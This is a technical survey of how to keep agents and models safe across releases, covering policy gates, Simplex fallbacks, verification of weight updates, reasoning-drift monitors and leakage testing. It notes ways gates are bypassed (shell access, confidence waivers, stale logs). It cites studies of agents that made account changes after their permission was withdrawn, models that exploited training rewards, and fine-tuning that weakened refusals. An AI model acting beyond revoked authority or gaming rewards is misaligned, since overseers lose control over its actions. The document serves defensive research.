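Every action has to pass through the gate. A rule in the prompt doesn't meet this condition because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted text the rule should control. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a gate for agents, which, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), intercepts tool calls and checks them outside the agent's code. But it covers only calls that go through AWS's gateway. An agent that can also run shell commands and finds a saved bank password can make a payment without passing through the gate. Wan and colleagues warn of a less obvious bypass, in which the gate waives its check whenever the generator reports high confidence.

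The gate must also be able to decide the rule from what it sees. Suppose the rule is "never pay a forged invoice". Let α now be the chance that the gate allows payment of a forged invoice, β the chance that it refuses a genuine one, and δ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how different the two look to the gate. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If a forgery looks exactly like a genuine invoice, δ is 0, and a gate that pays at most 1% of forgeries must refuse at least 99% of genuine invoices. A company can instead enforce "never pay an account that isn't on this list", because the gate can read the account number.

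Finally, the tools must still work the way the rule assumes. If a pay tool takes amounts in cents and the gate allows up to 50,000, a new release that switches the tool to dollars raises the limit from $500 to $50,000 without any change to the rule.

### Single actions and running totals

A limit on single actions holds across any mix of versions that all enforce it. Let L be the set of acceptable payments and Gᵢ the set that version i lets through. If Gᵢ ⊆ L for every version, each payment is in L whichever version handles it. This is true even if sessions switch versions or share data. Version 2's pay tool didn't meet this condition, which is why the $800 payment was allowed.

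Rules that depend on what an agent has already done require a record of its past calls. *Sapien* (2026), a policy system for agents, allows a tool call only if the past calls followed by the new one form the beginning of a permitted sequence. *LEANGUARD* (2026) supports similar rules, such as allowing a change at most once even if the agent retries after an unclear response. It includes a proof that, for every history, the program's decision matches the written rule. The proof assumes that the history is complete. If an update starts the gate with an empty log, the gate will allow a change that was already made, because its decision matches the rule only for the calls in the log. An operator must therefore carry the log over to the new version or keep it where both versions can use it.

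Agents that share a budget record can still overspend if they act at the same time. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit daily budget. Two agents each request a 1-credit transfer, both checks show 9 credits spent, and the team ends up spending 11. In a test with 256 competing transfers, a simple check followed by a payment let through 79 on average. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, protects the budget record from the start of the check until the payment is complete. It let through 50, the same number as a system that handled one transfer at a time. This works only if every change to the budget goes through MasuGate, so during a rollout neither the old version nor the new one can be allowed to bypass it.

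### The Simplex architecture

A gate can reject a payment and do nothing more, but a chemical plant keeps running after a gate rejects a command, so something else must control it. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides a replacement controller. They designed it so that engineers could upgrade software in running plants (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*). The usual protection against faults was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority. But upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect because the rest outvote them, and upgrading a majority brings the system down if the new software has a bug.

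Simplex pairs the untrusted new controller with a simple, verified one, and a decision module chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives precise definitions. An admissible state is one that satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable states, R, are the admissible states from which the simple controller can keep the system in R from then on. The new controller may stay in charge only if

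every state the system could reach before the next check is in R.

For example, suppose a tank must never hold more than 100 litres, and water enters at up to 5 litres a second. The simple controller closes the valve, which takes two seconds, so up to 10 more litres can enter. R therefore includes levels up to 90 litres while the valve is open. If the decision module checks once a second, it must switch to the simple controller when the level passes 85 litres.

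The decision module only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover after a command, not whether the command is correct. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. Under the new controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

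Sha and colleagues also describe how to install a new controller. It first receives live inputs and any saved state, and computes commands that the system monitors but doesn't use. Once its output has settled, the system switches the old controller off and the new one on. In a demonstration, they let audience members insert bugs into software that was balancing an upright pendulum. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to equipment for making semiconductors.

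### Why an assistant is harder to back up

A Simplex fallback can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling it and pulling up. The equivalent for a payments agent is to stop and send the invoice to a person.

A general assistant has no single action that is safe in every situation. Halting prevents further bad actions, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable, and an assistant that stops replying may fail someone who is describing a medical emergency. Engineers can calculate R for a tank because they know how water behaves, but nobody has a comparable model of everything an assistant might affect. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that developers can't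 list an agent's possible failures in advance. Even for physical systems, engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

Anthropic's automatic switch from Claude Fable 5 to an older Opus model resembles Simplex, with classifiers as the decision module. But the older model is also a large language model, and nobody has verified it in Sha's sense. Simplex is therefore more promising for narrow agents, or for particular tools within a general one, where developers can specify a safe stopping point.

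### Proving that new rules permit no more

The gate's own rules also change. Cedar is a language for writing permissions, which AWS developed and uses in its agent gateway. A Cedar rule set allows a request only if some "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. If S(P) is the set of requests that rule set P allows, new rules permit no more than old ones when

S(new) ⊆ S(old).

A tool can decide this automatically. It translates both rule sets into formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for a request that the new rules allow and the old ones don't. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes four possible results: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, and incomparable, meaning each rule set allows a request the other doesn't.

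Here is an old rule for the payments agent:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when   { context.amount <= 500 }
unless { context.supplierIsNew };
```

Suppose an administrator wants to be more careful with large payments and edits the last line:

```
unless { context.supplierIsNew && context.amount > 200 };
```

The edit adds a condition, so it looks stricter. But the condition narrows an exception, and the rule now allows more. The solver looks for a request that satisfies

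amount ≤ 500, and not (new supplier and amount > 200), and new supplier.

A $150 payment to a new supplier satisfies all three, so the verdict is "more permissive". If the administrator writes `||` (or) instead of `&&` (and), the rule allows only payments of up to $200 to existing suppliers. No request can then satisfy the new rule and violate the old one, and the verdict is "less permissive". AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a similar example, in which a longer exception accidentally allows discounts on limited-edition products.

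This proof covers every possible request. It is possible because Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which avoids the undecidability that Gupta and colleagues found for updates to ordinary programs. AWS used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify the translation into formulas.

The proof also simplifies a rollout. While some sessions have the old rules and others have the new ones, the sessions together allow at most S(old) ∪ S(new), which equals S(old) when the new rules are stricter. Delivering stricter rules late therefore keeps old permissions in place for longer but never creates new ones.

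However, the comparison covers only the rules. Cedar depends on other software to supply a daily total as a number in the request. If an update resets that number to zero, an unchanged rule allows more spending than before, even though the comparison returns "equivalent".

### Approvals granted under the old rules

Stricter rules apply to new requests but may not stop actions that were already approved. *ProcRoute* (2026) controls which network addresses programs can reach, checking each connection when a program opens it. If an administrator later removes an address from the allowed list, new connections to it fail but existing ones can continue. The prototype therefore numbers each set of rules, labels connections with the current number, and searches every second for outdated connections to close.

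A similar gap affects agents. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested customer-service agents on three tasks, such as changing an address, and withdrew permission just before the agent made its first change. Five models made 13 changes without permission when nothing checked it at the moment of the change, and none when something did. When a model received notice of the withdrawal earlier, it held back on its own, but an operator can't count on the notice arriving in time.

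Cancelling everything approved under old rules is safe, but it also blocks actions that the new rules allow. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) tested a gate that rejects proposals made under an outdated policy. The gate prevented wrong actions but also blocked all 120 actions that the current policy allowed. When agents reread the policy and made new proposals, those included all 120. In a separate test that added the version check to such new proposals, only 83 of 120 went through. Like the version number on a data snapshot, a policy's version number doesn't show whether a change affects a particular action.

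For the payments agent, it makes more sense to apply the current rules again at the moment of payment. If the limit drops from $500 to $300, a pending $400 payment fails and a pending $200 payment succeeds. Peng and Wu propose either doing the same for budgets or reserving the money when the system asks a person for approval. Reserving the money keeps other spending from invalidating the approval, but a stricter rule should still be able to block the payment.

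*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends requiring two signatures before looser rules take effect, but applying stricter rules immediately and telling the people concerned afterwards. To undo a faulty rule change, the operator publishes the old rules under a new number and revokes approvals made under the faulty ones. Reusing the old number could make revoked approvals valid again. The paper's reason for applying stricter rules immediately is that refusing an action creates no new security risk. This is usually right, but a rule that blocks the tool for cancelling payments could stop the agent from preventing a bad payment.

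### Keeping the same guarantees across releases

A developer can also fix a few rules in advance and refuse to release any version that breaks them. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) does this for an agent system called Antahkarana. Its central rule is that every action requires a single-use token, which a control program issues after approving that action. Before developers add a feature, they write the tests it must pass, and each release must also pass all earlier tests.

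Soni checked the central rule and two related ones on a simplified model of the system with 291 reachable states, and all three held in every state. To show that the checker could detect failures, Soni gave it deliberately broken models. The checker found a way around the control program in four steps and a reused token in five. Over six further releases, the number of tests grew from 122 to 563, and Soni reports that the original safety rules held without change. One release added three features without needing a new rule.

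Rechecking the same small model always gives the same answer, so the result is informative only if the model still matches the code. To test the match, Soni ran a million artificial records of permitted behaviour and one record of a bypass through the model, which accepted all the permitted records and rejected the bypass. These tests are useful evidence but don't prove anything about the full program. Soni also wrote and ran the tests, and acknowledges that outsiders still need to check the results. The system can tighten its own rules automatically but needs a person to loosen them.

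### Monitors that depend on the model

Some outside checks learn what is normal from one model's behaviour, and these don't carry over to the next model. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a monitor that converts an agent's written reasoning into vectors, or lists of numbers. Let g be the average vector from approved test runs and p the average from recent use. The monitor measures

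D = 1 − cos(g, p),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. D is 0 when they point in the same direction, and the monitor raises an alarm when D passes a threshold.

A new model may express the same reasoning differently, which could set off false alarms. It could also reason badly while staying close to the old average. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require four steps when the model changes: suspend the agent, discard the old average and recent records, calculate a new average and threshold from new test runs, and return the agent to service only if it passes.

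The threshold needs as much care as the average. In the simulation, a common way of setting it flagged about 90% of normally behaving high-risk agents because it didn't account for the smaller number of recent runs. A corrected method flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten normal ones. The simulation used artificial vectors and large alterations, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect subtle changes in a real model. It also didn't include a model update.

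Suspending the agent defeats the purpose of a live update, but an operator could avoid most of the delay by using an approach borrowed from Simplex. The candidate would run on copies of real requests, with its actions disabled, until it had produced enough reasoning to set a new baseline. For high-risk agents, Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 samples. Meanwhile, the old model would keep serving users under the old baseline. The operator would then switch the model and the monitor's settings together.

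## Can new weights be proved to keep a property of the old ones?

A gate can enforce a payment limit whatever the model does, but it can't make a fraud detector recognise a forged invoice. That ability lies in the detector's weights, so any proof of it must be about those weights. When the operator retrains the detector, the old proof no longer applies.

For ordinary software, a verifier can often keep most of an old proof, because a typical change affects a small part of a large program. But *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) points out that most updates to a neural network alter weights across one or many layers. Each weight also contributes to many different answers. If retraining raises one weight in the first layer, it can change the inputs to every later layer, for forged and genuine invoices alike. The developer therefore can't separate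 out a part of the old proof that the update leaves intact.

Researchers have tried to get around this by bounding the difference between the old and new networks, using the old proof as a guide to a new one, or working out in advance which new weights would be acceptable.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Suppose the old detector computes a risk score of 3.0x from an input x between 0 and 10, and the new one computes 3.1x. A verifier that bounds each score separately gets a range of 0 to 30 for the old score and 0 to 31 for the new one. Those ranges alone would allow the scores to differ by as much as 31. But both detectors receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which is never more than 1.

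*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced differential verification, which applies this idea to a whole network. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, bound the difference layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, then

difference after the layer = W_old × (difference before it) + (W_old − W_new) × (new network's values) + (b_old − b_new).

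Between these steps, the networks apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When a verifier can't determine whether a value is negative, it has to approximate the result, and the errors add up. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives the example of two identical networks. Tracking the difference between them proves that their outputs match exactly, while bounding each network separately accumulates errors.

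The result is a proof of ε-equivalence, which means that for every input x in a chosen region,

|f_old(x) − f_new(x)| < ε.

This carries a property over to the new network if the old one satisfies it by a wide enough margin. If the old risk score never exceeds 30 and the limit is 35, a proof with ε = 2 shows that the new score stays within the limit.

Proving that two networks always choose the same category is harder. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the networks doesn't help, because a tiny difference can change the choice wherever the old network is nearly undecided. They therefore require agreement only where the old network is confident. A confidence of 90% means that the winning category's raw score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the update changes every such lead by less than 2.2, the choice stays the same.

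They tested their tool, VeryDiff, mainly on pruned networks, from which developers have removed some weights to save computation. For networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, it proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. For networks that recognize handwritten digits, the counts were 352 and 175. On a set of particle-physics networks, VeryDiff proved agreement on confident decisions in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. VeryDiff's advantage may shrink as the old and new weights move further apart, which would limit its use after extensive retraining. Equivalence also preserves the old network's mistakes, so the developer has to exclude from the proof any inputs on which the update is supposed to change the answer.

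### Using the old proof as a guide

Many verifiers divide a problem into cases. If the bounds on a network's output are too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks one ReLU and treats negative and non-negative inputs to it as separate cases. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that violates the property. The finished proof is a tree whose leaves are the proved cases.

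Ugare and colleagues built IVAN, a tool that starts checking the new network from the old proof's tree of splits. In their small example, the old proof took nine bound calculations, four of which failed and led to further splits. Starting from the five final cases reduces the new check to five calculations, and removing splits that had helped little reduces it to three.

The new proof is as reliable as one built from scratch. The cases cover every input whatever the weights are, and IVAN checks each case on the new network. If the two networks differ more than expected, IVAN has to split the cases further, which takes longer, but it doesn't accept a false property. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as proving the property from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on collision-avoidance networks.

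In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use the old tree to search first where violations are most likely. On 1,445 problems involving 15 pruned or compressed networks, their tool was faster than IVAN at rejecting networks that violated the property, but only about as fast at confirming that the property held.

Reusing earlier proofs doesn't always save time. Some verifiers store a template, a range of values at a middle layer from which they have already proved the property. If a later query's values at that layer all fall inside the range, the verifier can stop. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that templates are very unlikely to help for some networks. Different queries can leave different ReLUs undecided, and a template broad enough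 to cover them all may be too imprecise to prove anything. Their tool, which decides whether and where to use templates, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

### Certifying a region of weights in advance

Those methods can't start until the new weights exist. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead certify a region of possible weights before anyone trains the update. Let θ be the current weights, and let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly the network does on an input x whose correct answer is y. A connected region T that contains θ is a locally invariant domain if

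for every θ′ in T, E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here E is the average over the inputs the network will receive, and δ is the highest average the developer will accept. In the experiments, φ is the error rate, so δ = 0.1 means every model in the region must be right at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds whatever data and training method the developer uses for the update. But it only bounds an average, so it is weaker than a safety property, and a detector that is right 90% of the time may still miss forged invoices.

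For example, suppose a detector has one weight in each of two layers. It computes

score = w₂ × ReLU(w₁ × x)

and flags an invoice if the score is at least 9. A forged invoice has x = 4 and a genuine one has x = 1. Both weights are currently 2, so the invoices score 16 and 4, and the detector is right about both. The developer wants every update to keep it that way.

The simplest region is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose both weights can range from 1.5 to 2.9. Interval arithmetic carries these limits through the network:

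| Invoice | Value after the first layer | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged (x = 4) | 6 to 11.6 | 9 to 33.64 | Always flagged |
| Genuine (x = 1) | 1.5 to 2.9 | 2.25 to 8.41 | Never flagged |

Every pair of weights in the box meets the requirement, although the calculation didn't test any pair individually. On a real network, calculating such bounds takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

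A region that contains only the current weights also satisfies the definition, but it allows no updates. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search for a large region by maximising

size of T + λ × (δ − worst-case average of φ in T).

The worst case comes from the interval bounds, and λ is a penalty that increases when the region breaks the requirement. The program alternates between adjusting the region and adjusting the penalty. In the example, a box from 1.9 to 2.1 can grow, since the forged invoice scores at least 14.44 and the genuine one at most 4.41. If the lower limits fall to 1.4, the forged invoice could score as low as 7.84, and the penalty raises the limits again. The search needs a measure that changes smoothly, so the researchers use a substitute for accuracy that does, then calculate the final certificate from accuracy itself.

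Training can then produce any new weights, and the developer moves each weight outside the box to the nearest limit, a step called projection. If training produces w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 2.0, the forged invoice would score 8 and go undetected. Projection raises w₁ to 1.5, so the invoice scores 12 and is detected. Projection can also change a harmless update. With w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 2.5, the detector would classify both invoices correctly, but projection still raises w₁ to 1.5 because 1.2 is outside the box.

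A real detector will face invoices that nobody has collected yet, so the developer has to estimate the average from N examples. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the developer can have confidence 1 − β in the guarantee when

worst-case average on the examples ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With δ = 10%, 95% confidence and 1,000 examples, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so the worst-case error on the examples must be at most 6.1%. With 10,000 examples, the correction is 1.2 points. The certificate combines a proof about the weights with a statistical bound about the inputs. The examples must be a random sample of what the detector will face, and they shouldn't be the ones used to choose the box, because the box can overfit those. For a live update, the sample should also include sessions already in progress.

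### What the experiments certified

| Experiment | What the certificate covered | What later updates could change |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, learned two at a time | Minimum accuracy on digits already learned | All of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer |
| Small photographs, learned two categories at a time | Minimum accuracy on categories already learned | Only the final classifier of ResNet18, an image network |
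| Hate-speech detection | Minimum accuracy on the original dataset, averaged over the categories | One linear layer |
| Sentiment in several languages | Minimum accuracy on English reviews, averaged over the categories | One linear layer |

In the last two experiments, commercial and open language models turned each text into a list of numbers, and the linear layer classified that list. The language models never changed. In the hate speech experiment, the researchers trained the layer on one dataset and then updated it on five others. The limits sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset, but the certificates guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the old one. In the multilingual experiment, the updated layers performed about as well as an established method that offers no guarantee.

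The digit experiment is a stronger test because every weight could change. The method was competitive with others even in the hardest setting, where the network had to distinguish all the digits learned so far. With photographs, some guaranteed minimums were below the accuracy that other methods achieved. This is normal for a worst-case guarantee, but a developer who relied only on the certificate could reject a good model.

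A larger region isn't always more useful, because the search tends to widen the limits on weights that have little effect and freeze the ones that matter for the next task. In one digit test, an ordinary region allowed only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used a small amount of data from that task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze, accuracy rose to 73%. The method can therefore work much better when the developer knows roughly what the next update is for.

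### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds get worse as networks become deeper and wider, partly because real uncertainty multiplies across layers. If ten layers have one weight each, all equal to 1 and free to vary by 10%, the output can be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.59 times its original value.

Interval arithmetic also ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both carry the value from the detector's first layer, which lies between 6 and 11.6, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and gives a range from −5.6 to 5.6. The calculation for the next layer then starts from that inflated range.

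Uncertainty in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the search gives early weights narrow limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network the early layers may become effectively frozen. The two-weight detector has the same trade-off, because if w₁ stays at 2, w₂ can range from 1.125 to just under 4.5. Updating only the last layer of a large model avoids most of this problem but rules out most of the changes a developer might want to make.

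### Limiting how far each answer can move

Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026), in *Reference-Tail Trust*, keep the incumbent's weights and let a learned module adjust the values that pass between its layers. For every category, the probability that the system gives must satisfy

p_served ≥ e^(−H) × p_incumbent,

where H is a limit that the operator sets. With H = 0.1, if the incumbent gives an invoice an 80% probability of being forged, the adjusted system must give at least 72%.

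A separate checker calculates how much the remaining layers could amplify each adjustment. If the checker can't confirm that the limit holds, the system uses the incumbent's answer, much as Simplex falls back on its simple controller. The guarantee applies to each answer separately and holds even if the learned module is bad. But it doesn't preserve every decision. If the incumbent gives a 51% probability of forgery, the adjusted system can give one as low as 46%, which may change the verdict from "forged" to "genuine".

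These limits allow only small improvements. On a benchmark for classifying papers in a citation network, the average gain was equivalent to a relative increase of about 0.65% in the probability of the correct category. Each run took 1.42 times as long as the incumbent alone. Under the same limit, a simpler method that adjusted only the final output gained about 0.56% and took 1.25 times as long. Most of the tests used graph networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items.

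### An unchanged file and a changed model

Keeping weights inside a box preserves a property only if someone has derived the box from that property. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use boxes that come from compression instead. A compressed language model may store each weight as one of 16 codes, each standing for a small range of values called a cell. Their method teaches the model new facts by moving weights only within their cells, so that rounding the updated weights recovers the released file exactly. For example, if the file stores a weight as 0.50 and its cell runs from 0.45 to 0.55, an update can change the weight to 0.53.

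Liu and colleagues confirmed exact recovery for 24 billion weights in a 27-billion-parameter model. An operator can therefore always remove the update and return to the tested version. But the researchers explicitly don't claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model, which computes a different function. In one sequence of updates, the first update alone reduced the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, by 8.2 points. In another experiment, training failed badly, and the researchers then moved every weight back into its cell. The resulting model still couldn't predict text, although it rounded to the released file. A registry that identifies models only by that file would record no change in either case.

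A proof about the structure of an update has a similar limitation. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a developer can prove, without revealing the weights, that an update changes only a limited number of them or has some other agreed structure. This can expose an undisclosed change, but an update with the agreed structure may still remove a safeguard.

### How far proofs reach

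The largest model in this research has 27 billion parameters, but the guarantee for it concerns rounding. Proofs about behaviour cover much smaller networks. Das and colleagues studied the limits of templates on networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare one network's answers to two similar inputs. They tested their verifier on collision-avoidance networks and classifiers for small images. *BlockCert* (2025) says the leading verifiers give guarantees for "moderately sized models".

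Even a verifier that could handle a large language model would need a precise statement to prove. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can list ranges of distance and speed and the advice that would be wrong in each. Harmlessness in open conversation has no such formal specification, because whether a reply is harmful can depend on who is asking, what they plan to do and what they said twenty messages earlier. A developer could define φ as the score from an automated harm detector, but the detector's mistakes would then carry over to the certificate. The certificate would also cover only the average conversation, while someone trying to get a harmful answer will look for unusual ones.

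Proofs are more promising for the filters that screen messages to or from the main model. A filter has a fixed set of possible outputs and a collection of labelled examples, so a developer can state exactly what accuracy an update must preserve. The hate-speech experiments show that such proofs are already feasible when the update changes only the filter's last layer.

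## What can testing certify about a replacement model?

Developers can't prove how a large language model will behave, so when they replace one they have to rely mostly on tests. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually also changes behaviour it wasn't meant to change. This makes testing more work, because developers can't check only the intended change.

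### How far small updates spread

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed. In some experiments, models that learned to exploit flaws in their training rewards later misbehaved in other agent tasks. Researchers have also developed ways to protect refusals during fine-tuning, but it isn't clear that the protection lasts through a long series of different updates.

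Those studies looked for particular harms. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, instead counted every decision that an update changed. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 medical questions, then gave the old and new versions the same questions from eleven fields. Of every 10,000 questions, 1,840 were medical, and the update changed the answers to about 407 of them. It also changed the answers to about 808 of the other 8,160, so about two-thirds of the changes were outside medicine.

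### Declaring a change before training

Usama and Qadir ask the developer to state, before training, the set of inputs on which behaviour will change. They call this set the declared change envelope, E. The developer can define E with a rule, such as "medical questions", or with a description that a fixed model applies to each input. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Without this commitment, a developer could wait to see which answers changed, define E as the inputs that produced them, and report a perfect result.

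After training, the operator tries out the candidate on copies of live requests, much as Simplex tries out a new controller. This is called shadowing. If d₀(x) and d₁(x) are the two models' decisions on input x, the leakage is

λ = P(d₀(x) ≠ d₁(x), given that x is outside E).

For the medical update, λ is 808/8,160, or 9.9%. Low leakage means little if the envelope is very large, since an envelope that covers every input has no leakage. Usama and Qadir therefore report the envelope's share of traffic alongside λ.

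Measuring leakage doesn't require correct answers, so it can be done on live requests, which don't come with them. But improvements outside the envelope also count as leakage. The method shows where an update changed the model's behavior, which matters to regulators who accept changes declared in advance, but it doesn't show whether the changes were good.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

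Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that leakage is below 5%, and testing finds no changed decisions outside the envelope. If the true leakage rate were 5% or more, the chance of seeing n unchanged decisions would be at most 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 inputs are enough if the operator fixes that number in advance and checks the result only once.

In practice, people watch test results arrive and stop when the results look good, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2% limit and recalculated an ordinary statistical bound after every five inputs. This procedure passed 33% of the updates instead of the intended 5%.

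An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the operator looks. With no changes in t inputs, Usama and Qadir's main test rules out leakage above 5% once

0.95ᵗ ≤ 0.05 / (t + 1).

This first holds at t = 158. The extra inputs are needed mostly because the developer can use the same data to certify 5%, 2% or any other limit. If the developer commits to the 5% limit beforehand, another anytime-valid test in the paper needs only 68 inputs.

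Updates that leak a little take much longer to certify. When the true leakage is 1% and the limit is 2%, the flexible test needs a median of 2,340 inputs and the committed test needs 1,070.

### Where the changes landed

Usama and Qadir trained 256 versions of six models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some updates changed every weight, and others trained only a small adapter (a method called LoRA). The researchers also tried learning from preferences, reinforcement learning and direct editing of stored facts. The main experiments used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions, and a model's decision was the option letter to which it assigned the highest probability.

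The table gives results for adapter updates to two models. The "news rule" told the model to file science and technology stories under business.

| Update | Model | Traffic inside the envelope | Leakage | Changed decisions inside the envelope | Accuracy change outside, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 18.4% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 |
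| Legal | Qwen2.5-7B | 11.1% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 |
| Legal | Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
| News rule | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 |
| News rule | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 |

Across repeated runs, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were inside the envelope. A small share of the changes is numerical noise, which arises because servers process requests in batches and the grouping affects how numbers are rounded. Rerunning the unchanged models with different batches altered 0.71% of Qwen's decisions and 0.95% of Llama's, far less than any update in the table did.

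An ordinary accuracy check would have missed most of the medical and legal leakage. Outside medicine, Qwen's accuracy rose by 1.1 points after the medical update, but 7.7% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Leakage persisted even at 72 billion parameters, at about 7% for medical updates and about 14% for the news rule. The exception was reinforcement learning on maths problems, which leaked at most 2% on models already good at maths.

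Training on the news rule also changed answers outside news, partly because the model had learned to prefer the letter C. The training examples always listed business as option C and science as option D, and more than 80% of the changed answers outside news moved to C. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's leakage to 7.9%, still well above the noise.

An update that taught only false facts did worse. In every training example, the answer labeled correct differed from the incumbent's, so the model learned to avoid the incumbent's answer everywhere. Qwen's accuracy outside the envelope fell to 7.6%, below the 28.6% expected from guessing.

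Refusals were more stable. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1% of the models' decisions on whether to refuse, while noise changed 0.3% to 1.0%. An update can therefore change many ordinary answers without removing this safeguard, though the result covers only one mild kind of training.

To declare a more realistic envelope instead, a developer has to predict which other answers the update will change. A description of the update's subject predicted this about as well as a coin toss. A short trial run of the training usually predicted it much better, but keeping leakage to 5% would still have required declaring 19% to 40% of all traffic, so a developer who wants to certify a narrow envelope has to train the model differently.

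### Holding the other answers in place

Leakage closely followed one quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities have moved. If the incumbent gives option y probability p₀(y) and the candidate gives it p₁(y), then

KL = Σ p₀(y) × ln(p₀(y) / p₁(y)),

where the sum covers all the options. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. Let g be the gap between the incumbent's two most likely options. Usama and Qadir prove that an update can change the decision only if

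KL ≥ g²/2.

For example, if the incumbent gives option A 60% and option B 40%, then g is 0.2 and the KL must be at least 0.02 for the candidate to switch. A candidate that gives each option 50%, and so is about to switch, has a KL of 0.0201. If the incumbent instead gives A 95% and B 5%, the KL must be at least 0.405. A small shift in probabilities can therefore change only close decisions.

Ranking the 256 trained versions by their average KL outside the envelope gave almost the same order as ranking them by leakage (a rank correlation of 0.94). The usual precautions restrict something other than KL outside the envelope. Scaling an adapter down to a quarter of its strength, for instance, still left at least 4.4% leakage, and it cut the news rule's effect from 83 percentage points to between 36 and 45. Penalising change on the training questions restricts the model where the developer wants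 it to change.

The remedy that worked is called anchoring. While the model learns the new task, it also sees ordinary prompts without correct answers, and training penalises it for moving away from the incumbent's probabilities on them:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL on the anchor prompts.

With β = 10, leakage from the medical update fell from 9.9% to 1.4% on Qwen and from 15.9% to 2.5% on Llama. Leakage from the news rule fell from 21.8% to 1.1% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 2.0% on Llama, and the rule kept its full effect. Anchored medical, legal and news updates to both models were certified as having at most 5% leakage, using 200 to 1,750 unlabelled inputs, but none of the plain adapter updates were. The results held up on questions the researchers set aside until the end.

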